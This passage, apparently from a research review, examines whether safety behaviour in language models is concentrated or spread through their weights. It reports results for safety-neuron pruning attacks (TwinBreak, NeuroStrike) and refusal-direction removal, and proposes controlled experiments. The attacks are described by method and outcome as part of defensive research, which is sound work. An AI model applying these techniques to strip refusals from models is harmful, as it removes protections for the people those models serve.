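4. Restore them at the end, so that the finished model has both the old mechanism and whatever it learned in the meantime.

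The training set contained 1,000 pairs of preferred and rejected replies and 1,000 harmless examples. The next table gives the average harmfulness, from 0 to 1, of replies to 313 harmful requests before and after this training. TwinBreak and NeuroStrike are attacks that find and prune safety neurons. TwinBreak uses the same selection method as the training, and its score is based on the most harmful reply to each request over five rounds of pruning.

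| Model | TwinBreak | NeuroStrike | Direction removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.71, 0.23 | 0.50, 0.05 | 0.80, 0.08 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.81, 0.11 | 0.84, 0.03 | 0.75, 0.05 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.74, 0.33 | 0.79, 0.37 | 0.57, 0.30 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.79, 0.13 | 0.89, 0.44 | 0.70, 0.09 |

Dashtbani and Dmitrienko reran TwinBreak on the trained models, so it could target new safety neurons as well as the old ones. If refusal had moved to another small group of neurons, the attack should have found that group. TwinBreak prunes another 1% of the neurons each round, but after 15 rounds the scores were only between 0.25 and 0.39. NeuroStrike, which selects neurons differently, was still fairly effective against Llama 3.2 3B and Qwen3 4B.

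The controls separate the effect of disabling neurons from that of extra safety training. In Gemma, the same training with no neurons disabled lowered the TwinBreak score from 0.71 to 0.52, and disabling random neurons lowered it to 0.50. Disabling all the safety neurons at once lowered it to 0.38, and disabling them gradually lowered it to 0.23. Extra training helped somewhat, but most of the improvement from the gradual method came from making the network learn refusal without its usual neurons.

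The models' abilities declined modestly, by at most 3.7 points on any of four tests of knowledge and reasoning, and their accuracy on TruthfulQA rose by 9 to 14 points. All four models refused at most 4% of harmless requests that sound dangerous. The rate may be higher on other prompts, because 150 of the training examples came from the same benchmark as the 100 test prompts.

Results from a single test can be misleading, as other defenses show. Llama 3 8B trained with Circuit Breaker, a method that disrupts harmful internal states, scored 0.16 under TwinBreak and 0.24 under direction removal, but 0.79 under NeuroStrike. Its safety would have looked well distributed if only the first two tests had been run. With another defense, Deep Refusal, the model scored 0.07 under direction removal, but it also refused 48% of the harmless requests, up from 5%. The SafeLM comparison relied on direction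 removal alone, so it needs tests with other attacks and a measure of how often the models refuse harmless requests.

Dashtbani and Dmitrienko acknowledge that they didn't measure how densely safety is distributed, and that they use "denser" to mean less dependent on the original neurons. A model could become less dependent on those neurons just by having a small backup group. For example, if either of two groups of 50 neurons can produce a refusal, removing one group has no effect, even though refusal depends on only 100 neurons in total. The 15-round attack makes such a small backup unlikely, unless the backup neurons are hard for TwinBreak to detect. They also excluded fine-tuning attacks, so the results don't show that refusal became more durable under further training.

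### Raising the rank directly

The most literal way to spread a safety signal is to train for a higher rank. Nakamura did this in a network far smaller than a language model, with three layers and 128 hidden units. The network received 20 random numbers and learned a yes-or-no task based on four of them. A safety rule then required it to answer 0 whenever three other numbers all exceeded 1.

When the network was taught the rule by adding a single direction to its activations, the effective rank was one out of 128 dimensions, or 0.008. With ordinary fine-tuning, it was 0.173. With a term in the fine-tuning loss that favors a high stable rank, it was between 0.33 and 0.40, depending on the term's strength λ. The table shows how often the network followed the rule before and after the leading directions of the safety change were removed.

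| Training | Effective rank | Followed the rule before removal | After removing 40 directions | After removing 80 directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.17 | 96% | 26% | 7% |
| λ = 0.5 | 0.33 | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| λ = 5 | 0.40 | 86% | 100% | 100% |
| λ = 15 | 0.40 | 78% | 100% | 68% |
| λ = 50 | 0.40 | 71% | 10% | 14% |

A moderate λ produced a rule that withstood the removal of 80 directions. A very high λ produced a fragile rule with the same effective rank, so Nakamura warns against treating rank as a target. As λ increased, the network also followed the rule less often before any directions were removed.

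The perfect scores are suspicious, however. With λ = 5, the network followed the rule more often after losing 80 of its 128 directions than before. The safe answer is always 0, so a network too damaged to do anything but answer 0 would also score 100%. The network's accuracy on the original task after the removal would show whether the safety rule survived or the network broke.

### Neither necessary nor known to be sufficient

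The toy network is weak evidence about refusal in language models, and the extended refusals may have hidden a direction instead of spreading it. *Addition by Subtraction* gives stronger evidence, because its models withstood two kinds of intervention and it controlled for the extra training. Its method used only 2,000 examples. Pretraining therefore doesn't have to include deliberate safety data for refusal to depend less on a few neurons or one direction.

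Ordinary pretraining may still be necessary. All the language models in these experiments had already learned from web text what harmful requests look like, and they probably relied on that knowledge when they learned to refuse in new ways. Besides varying the content of the replies, the successful method also blocked the easiest solution, which suggests that late training tends to produce concentrated refusal unless something prevents it.

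None of these experiments tests whether putting safety data in pretraining is enough to spread safety through the weights. If content decides the concentration, pretraining on a corpus full of stock refusals would also produce concentrated refusal. That may have happened in the Qwen 1.5 base model, which stopped refusing most harmful requests when researchers removed one direction. SafeLM's dialogues and rewritten pages are more varied than stock refusals, so they are more likely to spread safety through the weights, but its developers changed the content and the stage of training together.

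## The measurements still missing and how to make them

To separate the effect of the training stage from the effect of the training content, researchers need to compare models that differ in only one of the two, using the same measurements on each. So far, they have made most of these measurements on post-trained models. The main exception is direction removal, which two groups have tried on models aligned during pretraining, with conflicting results.

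### A second removal test

Agnihotri and colleagues found that the model trained with SafeLM's full recipe lost the fewest refusals, but Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026) found in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* that pretraining-aligned models lost the most. They trained models with 3 billion parameters on 500 billion tokens. In about 10% of the documents, they inserted a short first-person comment judging the preceding text by a written list of values (a "constitution"). One model was trained on these comments throughout pretraining, another only in the final stage, and a third in both. Two control models were trained without the comments, and all five models went through the same instruction tuning.

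The models trained on comments resisted jailbreaks better than the controls. When Minder and colleagues removed the refusal direction, all five models lost much of their resistance. The models trained on comments lost the most, partly because they started with more. Minder and colleagues also suggest that stronger alignment may give a model a sharper internal representation of harm, which is easier to target.

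The edit had less effect on the models' values. Minder and colleagues measured these with multiple-choice questions about the constitution and with moral dilemmas that the training had not covered. After the edit, the models trained on comments from the start still did better than the others on both tests. Minder and colleagues take this as a sign that values sit deeper than refusals. But the edit removed a direction for refusing, and the models' values could depend on a different one. A fairer test would remove the direction that separates choices the constitution approves of from those it forbids.

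### What has been done

The table shows which measurements exist for each kind of model. "None found" means no such study turned up, though one may exist.

| Models | Set-difference pruning | Rank attribution | Direction removal | Token depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Post-trained chat models | Refusal (Wei and colleagues), harmful answers (Orgad and colleagues) | Wei and colleagues | Many models, starting with Arditi and colleagues | Qi and colleagues, Bach and colleagues |
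| Ordinary base models | Harmful answers only (Orgad and colleagues) | None found | A few models, with mixed results | Reference for the chat models |
| SafeLM versions | None found | None found | After instruction tuning (Agnihotri and colleagues) | Prefilling attacks (*Beyond Safe Data*) |
| Other pretraining-aligned models | None found | None found | After instruction tuning (Minder and colleagues) | Prefilling attacks (*Beyond Safe Data*) |

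Prefilling attacks measure token depth only indirectly, because they don't show how far into a reply safety training changes a model's predictions.

### The missing reference model

Measuring token depth requires a version of the model from before its safety training, and a model aligned during pretraining has no such version. Comparing the instruction-tuned SafeLM with its base model would measure only what instruction tuning added, because the base model has already learned from the safety data.

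A matched control model can serve as the reference instead. Both models can read the same harmful answer and give probabilities for each next token. However, two separately trained networks differ somewhat in their predictions even when their data are the same, because they start from different random weights. A second training run of the control shows how large this difference is. Let S be the safety-pretrained model, C the control and C′ the second run of the control. The divergence due to the training data at position t is then roughly

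D(t) = KL(S‖C at t) − KL(C′‖C at t)

Some of this remaining divergence is unrelated to safety. SafeLM's training data included many podcasts and lectures that the control's did not, so its style may differ on any subject. Subtracting D(t) for harmless answers from D(t) for harmful answers would remove much of this effect.

Comparing weights is harder. Ponkshe and colleagues could subtract a base model's weights from an aligned model's because post-training had started from that base model. Two networks trained separately may have equivalent neurons in different positions. Suppose an MLP module has two neurons with input weights (1, 0) and (0, 1). Swapping the neurons, along with their output weights, doesn't change what the module computes. But subtracting the new input weights from the old ones gives (1, −1) and (−1, 1), as if training had changed every input weight.

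The cosine similarity between SafeLM's refusal direction and the control's would be just as uninformative, because the two networks don't share a coordinate system. Researchers have to estimate a direction within each model and compare the effects of removing it.

Two of the models from Minder and colleagues avoid this problem. One is an ordinary control. The other received comments only in the final stage of pretraining and was identical to the control until that stage began. Researchers can therefore subtract the weights of the last shared checkpoint from those of each final model and compare the changes. Minder and colleagues have released their pretraining checkpoints along with the models.

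Pruning scores and ActSVD need only one model, as does a measure of entanglement from Wei and colleagues. They calculated how much the top safety directions overlap with the top utility directions in each weight matrix of Llama-2 7B chat, and found less overlap in MLP modules than in attention modules. Researchers could run all three methods on SafeLM and its control separately, then compare the resulting percentages, ranks and overlaps. The safety examples should contain each model's own refusals, because scores based on another model's refusals would partly reflect unfamiliar wording.

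### A crossed design

Researchers need to vary pretraining and post-training independently to separate their effects. Agnihotri and colleagues tested SafeLM checkpoints that had already been instruction-tuned, so the experiment should start from checkpoints saved before that step.

Minder and colleagues have already retuned SafeLM's base model on their own data. Their version refused 17.3% of harmless prompts in their tests, compared with 33.2% for the released SafeLM, but attacks succeeded on it more often. The released model's safety scores therefore partly reflect its instruction tuning.

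A suitable experiment would use two base models, one pretrained on raw data and one on SafeLM's rewritten pages and refusal dialogues. The second should not have trained on the warning token, which could create a concentrated safety signal of its own. Each base model would then receive three kinds of instruction tuning:

- ordinary conversations with no refusals
- the same conversations plus short refusals
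- the same conversations plus refusals that explain the reason

This gives six models. The refusals can be a small part of the mixture, since Minder and colleagues found that attack success fell sharply once they added any safety examples and fell only slightly further when the share rose above 5%.

Explained refusals often begin differently from short ones, and the opening alone may affect the result. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) represents the first tokens of a set of refusals as a matrix with one row per refusal and one column per possible token. Each row has a 1 in the column of its first token and zeros elsewhere. The stable rank of this matrix is the number of refusals divided by the number that begin with the most common token. For 40 refusals that all begin with "I", it is 1. If they are split equally among eight first tokens, it is 8. If 25 begin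 with "I" and the other 15 all begin differently, it is only 1.6, so a few unusual openings make little difference.

Labunets then trained the 1-billion-parameter OLMo-2 chat model to refuse 40 harmless chemistry questions, varying the number of different first tokens in the refusals from 1 to 16. With more varied openings, the refusal signal in the activations had a higher stable rank, and removing a single direction stopped fewer refusals. The experiment used only one small model, and Labunets doubts that varied openings would be a complete defense. Still, the short and explained refusals in the crossed design should use the same openings in the same proportions, so that any difference between them comes from the explanations.

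### Making the comparison fair

A model that refuses more often at the start can lose more refusals. Labunets controlled for this by using each model's first checkpoint that refused at least 60% of the requests. The crossed design could do the same for the models trained to refuse. But in Labunets' experiment, direction removal had its largest effect during a short period of training, so a comparison at a single refusal rate could be misleading. Repeating the comparison at a 90% refusal rate would show whether the result depends on when training stopped.

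The interventions should also reduce each model's general ability by the same amount. Orgad and colleagues allowed TriviaQA accuracy to drop by 5 percentage points, which would be far too much here. Sam and colleagues report TriviaQA scores between 5.8% and 12.7% for models of SafeLM's size, so such a drop would remove 39% of the highest score and 86% of the lowest. PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning with two options per question, would be a better measure. The same models score about 75% to 77% on it, about 25 points above chance, which is enough to detect a moderate loss. Perplexity on ordinary text would be a useful second measure because it doesn't depend on a small set of questions.

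Finally, researchers need to measure how much results vary between training runs. This requires at least a second run of the raw-data model, which also provides the C′ needed to measure token depth. But two runs give a very uncertain estimate of the variation. If results are normally distributed across runs, a single safety-pretrained model would have to differ from the average of two control runs by about 15.6 estimated standard deviations to be significant at the 5% level. With four control runs, the threshold falls to about 3.6.

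### What each answer predicts

The three candidate answers make different predictions for the four measurements.

| Measurement | Pretraining spreads safety out | Content decides | Broad understanding, narrow refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set-difference pruning | Refusals depend on more weights after safety pretraining | Refusals depend on more weights after training on explanations | A few weights control refusals in every model |
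| Rank attribution | Refusals depend on more ranks after safety pretraining | Refusals depend on more ranks after training on explanations | Refusals depend on few ranks, but recognizing harm depends on more |
| Direction removal | Refusals survive better after safety pretraining | Refusals survive better after training on explanations | Refusals end in every model, but some warnings remain |
| Token depth | Safety pretraining changes predictions throughout a reply | Depth depends on where the training examples turn away from harm | Post-training mainly changes the opening |

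The table uses invented numbers to show what share of harmful requests the models might still refuse after pruning under each answer. It assumes that every model refuses 80% of these requests before pruning, and that researchers prune each model until its PIQA accuracy falls by two points.

| Pretraining and refusals | Pretraining spreads safety out | Content decides | Broad understanding, narrow refusal |
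|---|---|---|---|
| Raw data, short | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Raw data, explained | 14% | 50% | 12% |
| Safety data, short | 52% | 30% | 13% |
| Safety data, explained | 56% | 54% | 14% |

The model pretrained on raw data and then trained on explained refusals is the most informative. If it still refuses half the requests, late training can spread refusal through the weights without any safety data in pretraining.

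Suppose a second run of the raw-data model with short refusals scored 17%, where the first scored 10%. The two runs would average 13.5%, with a standard deviation of about 5 points. In the first column, the safety-pretrained model with short refusals is 38.5 points above that average. This difference would not be significant, because with two runs it would have to exceed 77 points. With four runs and the same standard deviation, 18 points would be enough.

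The safety-pretrained model with short refusals is harder to interpret, since it might resist pruning either because it learned safety early or because SafeLM's texts are varied. That variety is why "content decides" also predicts an increase, to 30%. Two versions of a model from Minder and colleagues could help distinguish these explanations. One learned to predict the comments throughout pretraining and the other only at the end, but the training objective covered exactly the same tokens in both. If pruning or rank attribution showed that safety was more spread out in the early version, timing would be the likely reason. The match isn't perfect, though, because the late version read the annotated documents a second time, as context for the comments.

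### Base models, scale and cost

The two models tuned without refusals may refuse few requests, and the base models may refuse even fewer. Labunets found that the OLMo-2 base model refused so few that removing a direction made almost no difference. If a model refuses 4% of requests, removing a direction can lower its refusal rate by at most four percentage points, however concentrated its refusal is.

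Researchers could give these models the prompts from Maini and colleagues that begin a harmful text, and measure how often the models continue it harmfully. They could also compare the probabilities of a refusal opening and a compliant one, which shows small shifts even when the model never refuses. Orgad and colleagues' pruning method would work too, since it doesn't require the model to refuse.

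SafeLM is also small enough that pruning might fail in both it and its control, as it did in a Qwen chat model of similar size. The effects of pretraining may also be weaker in small models. On the moral dilemmas from Minder and colleagues, models trained on comments from the start outscored those trained on them only at the end by about 4 points with 1.7 billion parameters and 100 billion training tokens, and by about 19 points with 3 billion parameters and 500 billion tokens. The difference in jailbreak resistance was nearly the same in both cases. A null result at SafeLM's size would therefore not rule out an effect in larger models.

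Few larger pretraining-aligned models are public. Tice and colleagues have released their 6.9-billion-parameter models, which differ only in data relevant to alignment. That data wasn't about refusal, so pruning and rank attribution would have to target the models' choices between aligned and misaligned actions. This would test whether pretrained values are spread through the weights, but refusal could be different.

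New pretraining runs would take a lot of compute but would be feasible. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, or about 6 × 10²¹ operations for SafeLM's 1.7 billion parameters and 600 billion tokens. A GPU that sustains 400 trillion operations per second would need about 4,250 hours, so three more runs of the control would take nearly 13,000 GPU-hours. Instruction tuning takes far less compute, and the crossed design could begin with the existing checkpoints while the new runs are in progress.

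### When pruning fails

If a model still refuses after pruning, its safety may be spread through its weights, or the pruning may have removed the wrong ones. For example, if Wei and colleagues had deleted only the attention heads that best detected harmful requests, they might have concluded that refusal in Llama-2 chat was widely distributed.

Researchers must select the weights to prune separately in each model. *Mask2Shield* (2026) trained models with their safety neurons masked, then identified the safety neurons afresh in the finished models and pruned those. Across ten model configurations, the pruning attack succeeded on 80 to 279 of 313 prompts before the masked training and on 1 to 44 after it. But heavy pruning could damage a model's writing before harmful answers returned, so a pruned model that gives no harmful answers may be unable to write them. Researchers should therefore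 check whether its replies are still coherent.

Two further checks would show whether the selection is reliable. Researchers could divide the safety examples in half, select weights using each half separately, and see whether the two sets are largely the same. They could also score the remaining weights again after each round of pruning, as Dashtbani and Dmitrienko do with neurons, to find backup mechanisms that become active only after the first ones are removed.

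A more direct check is to plant a concentrated behavior and see whether the methods find it. For pruning, researchers could train only a few thousand chosen weights in SafeLM and its control to make both models refuse questions about gardening. For ActSVD, they could plant the same refusal with a rank-one addition to a single matrix. If the methods find the planted refusal in the control but miss it in SafeLM, they work less well on SafeLM, and its resistance to pruning would be weak evidence that its safety is spread out. If they find it in both models and SafeLM's ordinary refusals still survive pruning better than the control's, poor attribution becomes a less likely explanation for the difference. It would still be possible, because a planted mechanism may be easier to find than one that forms over 600 billion tokens.
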